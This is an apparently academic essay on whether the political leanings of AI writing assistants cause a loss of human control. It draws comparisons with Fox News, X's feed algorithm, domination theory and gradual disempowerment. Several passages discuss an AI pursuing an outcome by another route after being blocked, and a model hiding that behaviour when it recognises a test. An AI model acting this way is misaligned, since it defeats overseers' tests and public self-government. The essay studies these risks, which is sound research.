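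The assistant can compensate for the block only if it has information about it. If it sees only one message at a time, it will not compensate even if it has an aim. The testers should therefore tell some copies of the model that the edits are off and that support has fallen to 45, and tell others that support has risen to 85. A model trying to hold the country at 70 would lean further towards a higher retirement age in the first group and against it in the second. There is no reason to expect that pattern from a model that merely reacts to news about pensions.

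Testers could also mistake a change in traffic for compensation. Citizens who lose the editing feature may start asking the assistant more questions about pensions. Its answers would then influence more people, even if each answer leans no further than before and the assistant isn't trying to regain influence. The testers therefore have to compare answers to identical questions, not the assistant's total effect on opinion.

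The compensation might also come from outside the model. Suppose the company regularly retrains the assistant on whatever users approve of, and users happen to like prose that favours the reform. With the edits blocked, retraining might gradually strengthen the leaning in the summaries. The process would then be optimising for approval, and the drift would be a side effect. Or the managers might see support fall in the polls and rewrite the assistant's instructions by hand. Testers could tell these possibilities apart by running a quick test on a copy of the model that nobody is updating, and then following the whole service for several months.

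If the unchanging copy compensated, the case would be more than drift. An AI system would be pursuing an outcome by another route after people had blocked the first, which is close to what specialists mean by active loss of control. If compensation appeared only after managers changed the instructions, the company would be steering, and this would be ordinary manipulation by people. If no compensation appeared, the leaning would probably be just a disposition. That last conclusion is the least secure, because a capable model that recognised the test could avoid compensating during it.

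Tsirtsis and colleagues compared models' stated opinions with the leanings of their edits, though they didn't run a test of this kind. An agent trying to shift public opinion would presumably lean the same way in both, but the correlation was only moderate, at 0.41, and the two conflicted on atheism. This looks more like separate habits than the pursuit of an outcome. The evidence is indirect, though, since a model could have an aim on one topic and habits on the rest.

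### Who can set the leaning

Even if the model has no aim, someone may be able to choose which way it leans. The best evidence is the audit of Grok's "Explain this post" feature on X.

Tsirtsis and colleagues used 78 posts about abortion, each from a different account. They put each post into the instructions that X has published for the feature and sent the result to Grok with web search switched on. They collected five responses per post, each containing three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170 claims. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classify the claims as pro-choice, neutral or pro-life.

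When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its position and 10% opposed it, compared with more than half and 4% when a post was pro-life. The team's statistical model estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from 9 to 38. Grok also contradicted pro-choice posts slightly more often, by 4 points.

X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good response, and the team left them out one at a time to see what each one did. The guideline to provide context and backstory made neutral claims more common, and the one to include scientific studies made them less common. The guideline to offer "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives was the only one that significantly increased both biases. It added about 20 percentage points to the gap in support, most of the 24.

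The audit covers only posts from 2016 on a single topic, and a model, not a person, judged the claims. But the team used the same posts and the same judge with and without the guideline. An oddity in the posts or the judge could more easily explain a constant bias than one that largely disappears when the guideline is removed.

So in one sense somebody at X created this leaning by writing the sentence, perhaps without thinking about abortion. Whatever that person intended, X can change the leaning by rewriting the sentence, and a company that runs an editing assistant can change the assistant's leanings in the same way.

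Dennett's definition concerns what a controller *can* do, so a driver on a straight, empty road controls her car even while she isn't turning the wheel. If a company can move public opinion wherever it likes by rewriting an instruction, it may control public opinion even before it wants to change it, and the public would then have lost control to the company.

The amount of control would depend on how far the company could move opinion. The simple model gives a rough estimate for the retirement-age case. Suppose the company can set its assistant's neutral point anywhere from 0 to 100, everyone accepts the edits, and average support would otherwise be 50. The table shows the range of average support the company could produce, first with the whole market, and then as one of five equally popular companies when the other four assistants all pull towards 70.

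| Stubbornness | Company with the only assistant | One company of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34 to 66 | 52 to 58 |
| 0.7 | 46 to 54 | 50 to 52 |

With a stubbornness of 0.3 and no competitors, the company could put average support well above or well below the midpoint. It still couldn't bring about every possible state of public opinion, such as 20 or 90, so it would have only partial control in Dennett's sense. If people are as stubborn as the reader experiments loosely suggest, a monopolist could move the average by four points in either direction, which might still decide a close referendum.

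### Power that nobody uses

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that people can be unfree because someone has power over them, even if that person never uses it. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. The master could change his mind at any moment, so the slave still depends on the master's will. Pettit calls this condition *domination*.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws on Pettit's work to define domination as illegitimate power over another person. Having power over someone means being able to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, even if one never uses that ability. Bales writes about AI systems that dominate people, but the definition fits companies equally well. It can also cover influence on opinion, since Bales notes that people can exercise power by shaping what others believe and prefer.

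Such power isn't always illegitimate. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but the players consent to this and the coach uses the power for their benefit. Bales doesn't commit to a full account of legitimacy, but one factor he mentions is whether the holder could use the power against people's interests or without responding to them.

In the variant where the company notices the leaning and keeps it, the managers' power looks illegitimate by this standard. The citizens never consented to this power and don't know about it. The managers can keep, strengthen or reverse the leaning without consulting the citizens, and they keep it for their own reasons. They are already using this power, because they are choosing to leave the leaning in place and know what effect it has.

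Suppose the managers choose to remove the leaning, and average support returns to 50. On Pettit's account, the citizens are still dominated, because the managers could restore the leaning the next day, whereas a view that looks only at influence would count the problem as solved. To end the domination, someone outside the company would need the power to inspect the assistant and stop the managers from slanting it. The company's own published rules would protect the citizens less, because the company could rewrite them.

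This is a strong claim, and Bales accepts that some people will deny that an unused power disempowers anyone. It also applies well beyond AI, since a newspaper's owner has such a power over its readers. Someone who rejects Pettit's view can still say that the managers wrong the public by keeping the leaning, but would have to base the complaint on the six points of drift and the secrecy, not on what the managers might do next.

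### Companies that don't know or can't help it

A company can reply that it holds no such power if it doesn't know about the leaning, or if it has tried to remove it and failed, because in either case it can't choose whether to keep the leaning.

The appeal to ignorance does explain how the drift came about. In the variant where nobody notices, no manager chose the 70 or decided to leave it alone, so the drift isn't an exercise of anyone's power. But the managers know that they write the assistant's instructions. Even if they never learn that it already leans, they still have the power to tell it at any time to favour a higher or lower retirement age.

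A company that didn't know its instructions could slant the edits would have a better excuse, and it wouldn't be much of a threat until it learned that it had this power. After the audit of Grok, though, few developers could plausibly claim not to know that instructions can do this.

The appeal to inability depends on what the company can't do. The editing experiments suggest that a company might be unable to remove a leaning entirely but still able to strengthen, weaken or reverse it. It would then have power over the direction and size of the drift, and it could also withdraw the assistant. The reply works fully only if the company's changes have no predictable effect on the leaning, and the evidence from Grok and the editing models suggests that this is unusual.

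Sometimes the company that trained the model can't change the leaning. Eight of the nine models in the editing experiments are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run a copy. Google made Gemma, but it can't alter copies that other companies have already installed. A company that builds a writing assistant on one of those copies inherits the leaning, but can adjust it through its own instructions or further training. That company then has the power to set the leaning, though it may know much less about the model than Google does.

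Competition reduces a company's power more than it reduces the drift. With a stubbornness of 0.3, a company with no rivals could set average support anywhere within a 32-point range, but four rivals would narrow that range to about 6 points. But if all five assistants learned the same pull towards 70 from similar training data, average support would still settle at 56, and any one company that removed the pull from its own assistant would lower it by little more than a point.

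## Comparison with newspapers, television and social media feeds

Newspaper owners and television networks could slant what millions of people read or watched long before AI. Social media companies gained the same power when they began choosing which posts people see. One could therefore object that the retirement-age drift is nothing new.

### The parity argument

Media have always moved whole populations in a shared direction. For example, the influence of a national newspaper that favours later retirement is correlated, because it pushes all its readers the same way, and diffuse, because any single article has a tiny effect. People have complained about bias or bought a different paper, but few have said that humans had lost control. According to the parity argument, if an AI model moves opinion in the same way and by the same amount, its influence shouldn't count as loss of control either.

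The opinion model strengthens this argument. In the retirement-age case, the assistant's neutral point of 70 gets 14% of the weight in each person's next opinion. If people instead gave that 14% to a newspaper that always argued for 70, the equation would be the same, and average support would again settle at 56.4. So if the assistant takes some control from the public, the newspaper takes just as much, unless something the equation leaves out makes a difference.

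The newspaper might even seem worse, because its owner can want a particular result and print more editorials when polls go against them, whereas the assistant has no aim. If people stayed in control under a deliberate slant, it is hard to see how an accidental slant of the same size could take that control away.

Anyone who rejects the parity argument therefore has to show that AI influences people more than media do, or that its influence works differently in a way that matters for control.

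### How much television moves votes

The best-known measurement comes from the spread of Fox News, a conservative American cable channel launched in October 1996. Cable companies in neighbouring towns added it in different years, for reasons that had little to do with local politics, so DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, could compare 9,256 towns. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained the channel than in similar towns without it. The two groups had shown no such difference in earlier elections.

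Only about 35% of households could get Fox News in 2000, so the national effect was smaller, around 200,000 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan think this probably decided that very close election. Republicans also gained in Senate races that the channel had hardly covered, which suggests that it changed people's general political outlook, not just their opinion of George W. Bush.

*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the towns listed in the data as lacking Fox News actually had it. With better records, the estimate falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

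Their own method relied on the order of channels. People who flick through the channels watch the low-numbered ones more, and Fox News's number in each area depended largely on when the local cable company had a free slot. Where the channel's number led people to watch 2.5 more minutes a week, the Republican vote among those viewers rose by 0.3 points. The number did not predict how areas had voted in 1996. It also did not predict how much Fox News local satellite customers watched, as it would have if cable companies had given the channel a lower number in places that already liked it.

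Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose channels and change their views. In the model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote by 0.46 points in 2000 and by 6.34 points in 2008, when the channel had about twice the audience and a stronger slant. The 2008 figure depends on many assumptions about how influence builds up. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections*, applied the channel-order method to elections up to 2020 without such a model. They found little effect in 2000 and 2004, then an effect that grew steadily until 2016. In both 2016 and 2020, a channel position one standard deviation better raised the Republican presidential vote by about 0.6 points.

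Ash and colleagues also examined surveys of about 661,000 Americans and found that exposure to Fox News made people slightly more likely to call themselves Republicans. Li and Martin (2025), in *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements*, found that the channel also raised donations and primary votes for candidates from the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party.

### A feed that changed opinions

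Social media feeds are a closer comparison, because software selects what each person sees. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that added other posts and changed the order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

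People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues than those who stayed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the group past 5% of the others. The switch had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

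The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear and liberal ones 3% more likely. It cut posts from news organisations by 58% and led people to follow conservative activists.

Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who had been using it and then spent seven weeks on the chronological feed held much the same views as those who stayed on the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues think the influence persists because people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to. This inference is reasonable, but they did not switch the newly exposed users back and test them again. The people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the surveys did not record.

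### Whether AI has a larger effect

These studies and the research on AI mostly measure different things.

| Influence | Exposure | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News on local cable, corrected estimate | Up to four years | Republican share of the vote | 0.26 to 0.36 percentage points |
| X's algorithmic feed | Seven weeks | Index of views on policy and news | 0.12 standard deviations |
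| GPT-4o's default history summaries, compared with Wikipedia | Two short texts | Five-point scale from conservative to liberal | 0.10 points |
| Paragraphs written with AI, compared with people's own | One paragraph | Hundred-point scale of agreement | 1.41 points |

The Fox News figure is based on votes across whole towns, including people who never watched. The AI figures are based on answers people gave immediately after reading. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cautions that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always match, so the rows cannot be ranked by size.

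Converting a drift in opinion into votes requires further assumptions. Suppose that support for a higher retirement age is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that everyone above 50 votes for the reform. A drift in the average from 50 to 51 would then add about 1.6 percentage points to the vote in favour, and a drift to 56 would add about 9.5. Even the smaller gain is larger than the measured effect of Fox News in 2000, but it is calculated for an invented country where nearly everyone uses one assistant, whereas the Fox News effect was measured in real votes.

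A fairer test would measure both influences on one scale. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with a short video of a human advocate in this way, but the researchers had told the chatbots to argue for one side. There is no direct evidence yet that an AI assistant moves opinion more than television does when nobody has told it to persuade. The case against treating AI like older media therefore has to rest on how AI influences people.

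### Private conversations

Rival papers can quote a newspaper's editorial and opponents can answer it, but a chatbot's answer usually goes to one person. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations and found political content in 3.9% of them. People mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and they seldom stated an opinion. The conversations came from public collections that don't represent all users. Even a small share could matter, though, because people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to OpenAI.

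Conversations with AI assistants are private, which matters for control because other people can't correct an influence they never see. Social media feeds are also hard for outsiders to see. Every X user gets a different feed, and Gauthier and colleagues had to pay participants to install a browser extension to learn what their feeds contained. An assistant is easier to check in one respect, because a rival can send it the same message and read the reply.

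The retirement-age messages are only partly private, because friends read them and can argue with their content. But the friends have no reason to suspect that thousands of other writers got their phrasing from the same source.

### An unseen leaning

DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News's influence didn't fade between 2000 and 2004 as viewers learned what to expect, although they think the channel's slant should have been clear by 2000. This suggests that knowing about a slant isn't enough to resist it.

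Knowing that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them can still make people harder to sway. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that chatbots may have motives to persuade and may present one side of an issue. Their attitudes changed about half as much as those of people who got no warning. In one of the two experiments, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this gave no significant extra protection.

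In experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, a slanted assistant suggested text as people typed. According to Scientific American, participants mostly didn't notice the bias, and telling them about it before or after they wrote made no difference. Orchinik and Rand's result may differ because people in a conversation can treat the chatbot as an opponent, but the warnings in the two studies also differed. An assistant that edits messages is closer to the typing experiment, so publishing its leaning might protect people less than Orchinik and Rand's result suggests.

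People can also avoid a slant they know about. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, viewers prefer channels close to their own politics, so many liberals never watch Fox News. The audience splits and becomes slightly more polarised over ten simulated years. When Martin and Yurukoglu removed this preference from the model, people from both sides watched Fox News, and the whole population shifted to the right.

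That second simulation resembles the retirement-age case. People who don't know that an assistant has a slant on pensions can't choose a different one for that reason, so opponents of the reform are influenced in the same direction as supporters. This bears directly on control, because people can't decide whether to accept an influence they don't know about. It distinguishes assistants from newspapers with a known editorial line more than from feeds, since few X users would have known what the algorithm favoured.

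### Few suppliers

The Fox News effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which DellaVigna and Kaplan read as a sign that competition moderates influence. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated what would happen without competition. For each election, they compared the slant that would win the Republicans the most votes with the slant that would win the Democrats the most. In 2008, CNN, the most powerful single channel, could have swung 19% of the vote, while one owner of all three cable news channels could have swung 29%.

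They call this a worst case because it assumes an owner who cares only about votes. In their model, each channel would attract its largest audience with a fairly centrist slant, so an owner who also wanted viewers would have a reason to moderate the slant.

The market for AI models is also concentrated. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supply most business customers. That estimate doesn't show which assistants people use for personal messages, but the number of companies may matter less than who picks the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that for more than two years LinkedIn offered its members a built-in tool for improving their posts. Someone who uses such a tool gets whichever model the platform has chosen.

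Competition also works differently when suppliers lean the same way. Fox News stood well to the right of the other networks, so a viewer who changed channels heard different views. Models from different companies have largely similar leanings, so a citizen who changes assistants may get the same push towards 70.

When AI models from different companies share a leaning, people have less to gain by switching to another source. This is the clearest structural difference from a competitive press, and it bears on control because switching is the usual remedy. But it doesn't give anyone the power of a media monopolist, who could turn every outlet they own against a candidate. Five companies that happen to share a leaning can't redirect it together unless they coordinate.

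### Help with one's own thoughts

Unlike a newspaper, which gives people other people's opinions, an AI assistant helps them write down their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) used interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 sessions to examine how this affects writing. Reading the AI's suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of the work. Writers often began doing this before they had worked out what they thought, and then developed ideas from the suggestions. They noticed no influence and felt in full control because they could always change the final text.

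That feeling is accurate about the wording but may be wrong about the ideas. The typing experiments also suggest this. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that slanted suggestions shifted people's attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased views themselves.

Of the proposed differences, this one is the most closely connected to self-government, because it affects how people form a view before they defend it. But the researchers in the typing experiments slanted the assistant on purpose, and the retirement-age assistant mostly tidies messages that people have already drafted, so its users have usually formed an opinion by then. The difference would matter much more if people asked it what to write.

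### No editor who decides

A newspaper has an editor who can choose its line, while nobody chose the 70, but this contrast is weaker than it looks. X could change Grok's leaning on abortion by deleting a sentence, so a company can act as an editor. And much media slant has no single author. Martin and Yurukoglu cite research showing that the politics of newspaper owners explains little about how their papers lean. MSNBC, another cable news channel, moved left after 2006 as a business strategy. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

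Whether it matters that no editor directs the influence of AI models depends on what "human" means in "loss of human control". If the phrase means that no person is directing events, an unplanned drift caused by AI models could qualify, but a newspaper baron's campaign doesn't, because the baron is a person. If it means that the *public* has lost control, the baron's campaign is at least as bad as the drift, and the lack of an editor mainly deprives people of someone to blame, persuade or boycott.

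### The argument in reverse

The parity argument shows only that similar influences deserve similar verdicts, so it can also support the conclusion that older media reduced human control. Someone who is convinced that the retirement-age drift is a partial loss of control can conclude that the influence of concentrated media already was one. In the opinion model, the newspaper that always argues for 70 reduces the effect of people's original views by a third, as the assistant does. Counting media influence as a loss of control is consistent with Chin and colleagues' view that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

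The history of media policy gives the reversed argument some support. Democracies protect press freedom partly so that the government can't become the only voice, and many limit how many newspapers or stations one owner may hold. When the cable company Comcast merged with the broadcaster NBC Universal, the US Federal Communications Commission required it to place independent news channels next to the major ones in its channel list. According to Martin and Yurukoglu, the regulator cited the special importance of news to the public interest and set no such condition for other programmes. The condition regulated channel position, which Martin and Yurukoglu used to measure how television changes votes.

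Such rules show that people saw a danger, but not that they had already lost control. The rules also suggest that ordinary media seemed tolerable because critics of a slanted newspaper could start another one, and readers could tell the two apart.

Protections designed for the media fit AI models badly. Limits on ownership would not help if five separate companies trained models with the same leaning. Press freedom guards against a government that imposes its own views, but a company might invoke it to defend a slant in its model.

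### What each side must accept

People who use the parity argument to reject the label "loss of control" also have to accept what parity implies for regulation. Democracies put checks on media power even though nobody called it loss of control, so an assistant that words most of a country's political messages is a candidate for comparable checks. If these people would call it a loss of control for one owner to hold every newspaper and channel, their objection concerns the degree of influence, and a large enough drift would also count as loss of control.

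If diffuse, correlated influence from AI models counts as loss of human control, then the influence of Fox News and X's feed probably does too. The term would then describe much of modern politics, and AI would be one cause among several. Researchers have measured the political effects of Fox News and X's feed in real use, but nobody has yet done so for an AI assistant's default political leaning.

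They could avoid this by basing their case on what distinguishes the assistant, mainly that its leaning is hidden and that its rivals share it. Both are true of today's products, but if companies published their models' leanings and the models began to differ, an assistant that moved support to 56 would be much harder to distinguish from a newspaper that did the same.

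## Comparison with gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose influence over its own institutions even if no AI system seeks power and each one does its job as specified. The retirement-age drift also happens without anyone planning it, and both would be passive loss of control. But they affect different parts of self-government. A slanted newspaper or assistant changes what people want, while gradual disempowerment is mainly about people losing influence over what happens, even if they go on wanting the same things.

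### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason they stay that way is that they can't run without people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can neglect them too badly.

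AI could remove that need. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper, faster AI gains an advantage, and its competitors have to do the same. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Output might still grow, so the change could look like prosperity.

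A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages depends less on educated, productive citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens. Automated soldiers and police might not refuse orders, as human ones sometimes do. Elections could continue while AI drafted the laws, advised the ministers and carried out the policies.

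Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. A state can regulate a market, for example, but companies that profit from automation can also lobby the state and advertise to the public. Fixing a problem in one institution can also create one in another. If the state pays people an income because they no longer earn one, they rely on the state even though it no longer depends on them. At the end of this process, people can't command resources or influence outcomes, and they may not be able to regain those abilities.

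Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical parallels, and nobody has observed the whole process. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique, objects that they don't support their opening claim that institutions are fairly well aligned with people today. The retirement-age case has a similar weakness, because the original 50 may not have reflected the public's own view any more than the 56 did.

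### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture is the part of their argument closest to drift in public views. They treat ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Until now, every variant has needed people to hold it and pass it on. Useful practices, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ones could do only limited damage, because an ideology that destroyed its followers also lost the people who spread it.

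Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to create and consume it. AI is the first technology that could replace them in both roles. One model can write a story, another can recommend it, and a third can summarise it for someone who never reads the original. Ideas might then spread because AI systems handle them easily, whether or not people benefit.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. In 2023, a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make models from other companies behave like Sydney, though the pattern has done little actual harm.

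"Gradual Disempowerment" also predicts that AI will speed up cultural change. Societies took decades to learn to cope with spam and online radicalisation, and they would have less time to develop defences against new threats. Opting out would also become harder, because people who avoided AI would lose touch with a culture that increasingly depended on it.

Some of this already applies to the retirement-age assistant. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI guides what people create when it suggests phrasings. In their evolutionary terms, the assistant's edits resemble a copying error that is always in the same direction, because an opinion moves closer to 70 each time it passes from one person to another.

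But people still hold the opinion, write the messages, read them and vote. The drift therefore doesn't require AI to replace anyone, and it could begin long before the changes that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The old limit on harmful ideas, that societies which adopt them can collapse, gives no protection against this drift, because a six-point shift in support for a pension reform doesn't make a country collapse.

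### Changed wishes and lost influence

In gradual disempowerment, people's wishes stay the same but stop affecting outcomes, whereas drift changes the wishes and leaves their effect in place. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, draws nearly the same contrast for one person with an AI adviser, between "goals intact and hands tied" and "hands free and aim moved". The two changes can occur separately or together.

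| | People's wishes still have an effect | People's wishes have lost their effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Wishes unchanged** | Ordinary self-government: residents want to keep their library, and the council keeps it open. | Gradual disempowerment: citizens still want good schools, but a state that lives on AI profits no longer needs educated workers and closes them. |
| **Wishes changed** | Drift: average support for a higher retirement age moves from 50 to 56, and parliament raises the age. | Both: patients come to prefer an AI-run health service, vote for one, and later find that they can't change its priorities. |

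Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want. By that measure, a parliament that follows the public from 50 to 56 is as well aligned as before, so this definition doesn't capture the drift. They acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes what people want, and say that one can still ask how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That approach works for an ideology that ruins lives, but less well for pensions, where people disagree about which policy would be better for them.

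The sharp line between the columns also depends on which of the citizens' wishes count. Their present wishes keep their full effect on the law, but according to the simple model, the views they would have held without the assistant have about a third less effect on public opinion. Oberman measures a person's loss of power against the goals that person had at the start, and leaves changes in those goals for future work.

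The two problems call for different remedies. Giving citizens more direct power, for instance through referendums, could counter disempowerment, but it would also let the drift affect laws more quickly. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own proposals. They warn that more democracy would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural shifts, and they doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve citizens better in the long term.

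Drift could also hide disempowerment. People often check whether a government listens to its citizens by comparing its policies with public opinion. Suppose an automated pensions ministry would raise the retirement age whatever the public thought, and the assistant has meanwhile led the public to support this. Policy would match opinion, so the government would look responsive. Citizens would not discover that their wishes no longer counted until they wanted something else.

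### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. *Domination* is being under someone's illegitimate power. *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good life, including the ability to get food and shelter and form friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The company may dominate the citizens if it can set the assistant's leaning as it likes, but the assistant has no will of its own to impose on them. The drift also doesn't incapacitate anyone. A later retirement age might make some people's lives harder, but that burden would come from the law, which they could campaign against.

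Disenfranchisement seems the most likely fit, but on Bales's account humanity keeps its influence if decisions rest with voters, a single dictator or any other process in which humans have a central role. The citizens in the retirement-age case easily meet that condition. Even if the managers slanted the assistant on purpose, a smaller group of humans would still be in charge.

Bales considers AI systems that influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people want and believe. He writes that this "isn't disenfranchisement" but raises similar issues. This is the closest case in his paper to the drift, but he has in mind AI that uses such influence as a form of power, and the retirement-age assistant has no interests to serve. He also allows that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise people without aiming to, but leaves that possibility for other work. The drift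 alone therefore fits none of his three forms.

It does fit a broader definition. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't match her values. It gives the example of someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI to draft her comment to the authorities. If she sends a draft that misstates her position, she has acted against her values even though she sees the facts clearly. The same is true, to a small degree, of a citizen who sends a message after the assistant has moved it towards 70.

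Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The most common severe problem was a potential to distort the user's beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That rate is reassuring about severe harm to individuals, but it is little evidence about drift. The researchers rated each conversation separately, so an edit that moves one message by four points would look harmless every time. Their method is better at finding people who let Claude script their romantic messages word for word. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

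Sharma and colleagues consider gradual disempowerment more permanent and structural than anything they measured, but suggest a link between the two. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone, even if the joint work expresses values that aren't quite their own. Such work could then spread through the economy while humans still had their jobs.

### From drift to delegation

Drift could lead to disempowerment if it affected people's trust in AI. Suppose most assistants lean slightly towards the view that AI makes good decisions, and the public comes to agree. Voters then let an AI agency set the retirement age. Years later they change their minds, but by then nobody else knows how to run the pension system. This is only an argument, since no study has followed a population through the whole sequence.

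A small drift is enough to change the outcome because a vote has a threshold. If support for creating the agency averages 45 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 25, and everyone above 50 votes in favour, about 42% vote yes and the proposal fails. After average support rises by six points, about 52% vote yes and it passes.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) makes a stronger version of the argument. It calls culture the "entry point" of disempowerment because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It argues that misaligned culture leads to misaligned politics, then poor regulation, and then more AI in culture. Each step is possible but not automatic. For example, X's feed changed users' views on current issues without detectably changing which party they supported.

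There is good evidence that models share a pro-AI bias. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on investments, study, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists of five recommendations, usually in first place. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11%, compared with 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the estimated salary by 10%.

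All 11 models overestimated AI salaries by more than other salaries, so the leaning towards AI is correlated across companies. But recommending a career in AI is different from recommending that AI govern. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) finds no consistent preference when models choose between an algorithm's judgement and a person's, which weakens the case that models uniformly push people to delegate to AI.

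It is less clear that such a leaning changes what users want. In *CompanionSim* (2026), frequent AI users gave chatbots higher trust ratings. Using chatbots may build trust, but people who already trust them may also use them more.

Surveys on delegation have mixed results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, based on about 4,000 participants, found that people trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives. CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) gives the figure as 58%. In the same survey, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than those representatives. Part of this may reflect a low opinion of politicians.

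Americans seem much more cautious about specific decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of people surveyed had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that an "AI mayor" candidate in Tama City, near Tokyo, won 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022. People appear more willing to share decisions with AI than to hand them over. The same paper cites a study in which more than 60% of people would accept a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest.

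They might hand them over without a vote, however. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. In his model, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, ε, changes with each use:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

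Here η is the fraction of her remaining independence that each use converts into reliance, and δ is the fraction of her reliance that fades. If both stay constant, reliance settles at η/(η+δ). With η and δ both at 1%, she ends up following the advice half the time. If δ is only 0.25%, she follows it 80% of the time. A minister who consults an assistant on pensions could come to rely on it in the same way and keep the final say only formally. This could happen even if the assistant has no aim, though nobody has measured these rates for ministers or anyone else.

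An adviser that maximises its users' approval may have a reason to make them rely on it. In one of Oberman's examples, doing so lowers approval slightly at first and raises it by more later, so it never increases total approval in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. In data from Claude, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, which suggests that users can approve of the wrong things.

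Delegating decisions to AI doesn't in itself disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules or take authority back. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if they lose every realistic way to restore their influence. If parliament could abolish an AI pensions agency, the public would therefore keep its power. But if the public's trust in AI had drifted upwards, people might never want to use that power. Oberman makes a similar point about legal limits on AI's influence, which have to come from people who use AI themselves.

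### Assistants that are faithful to each user

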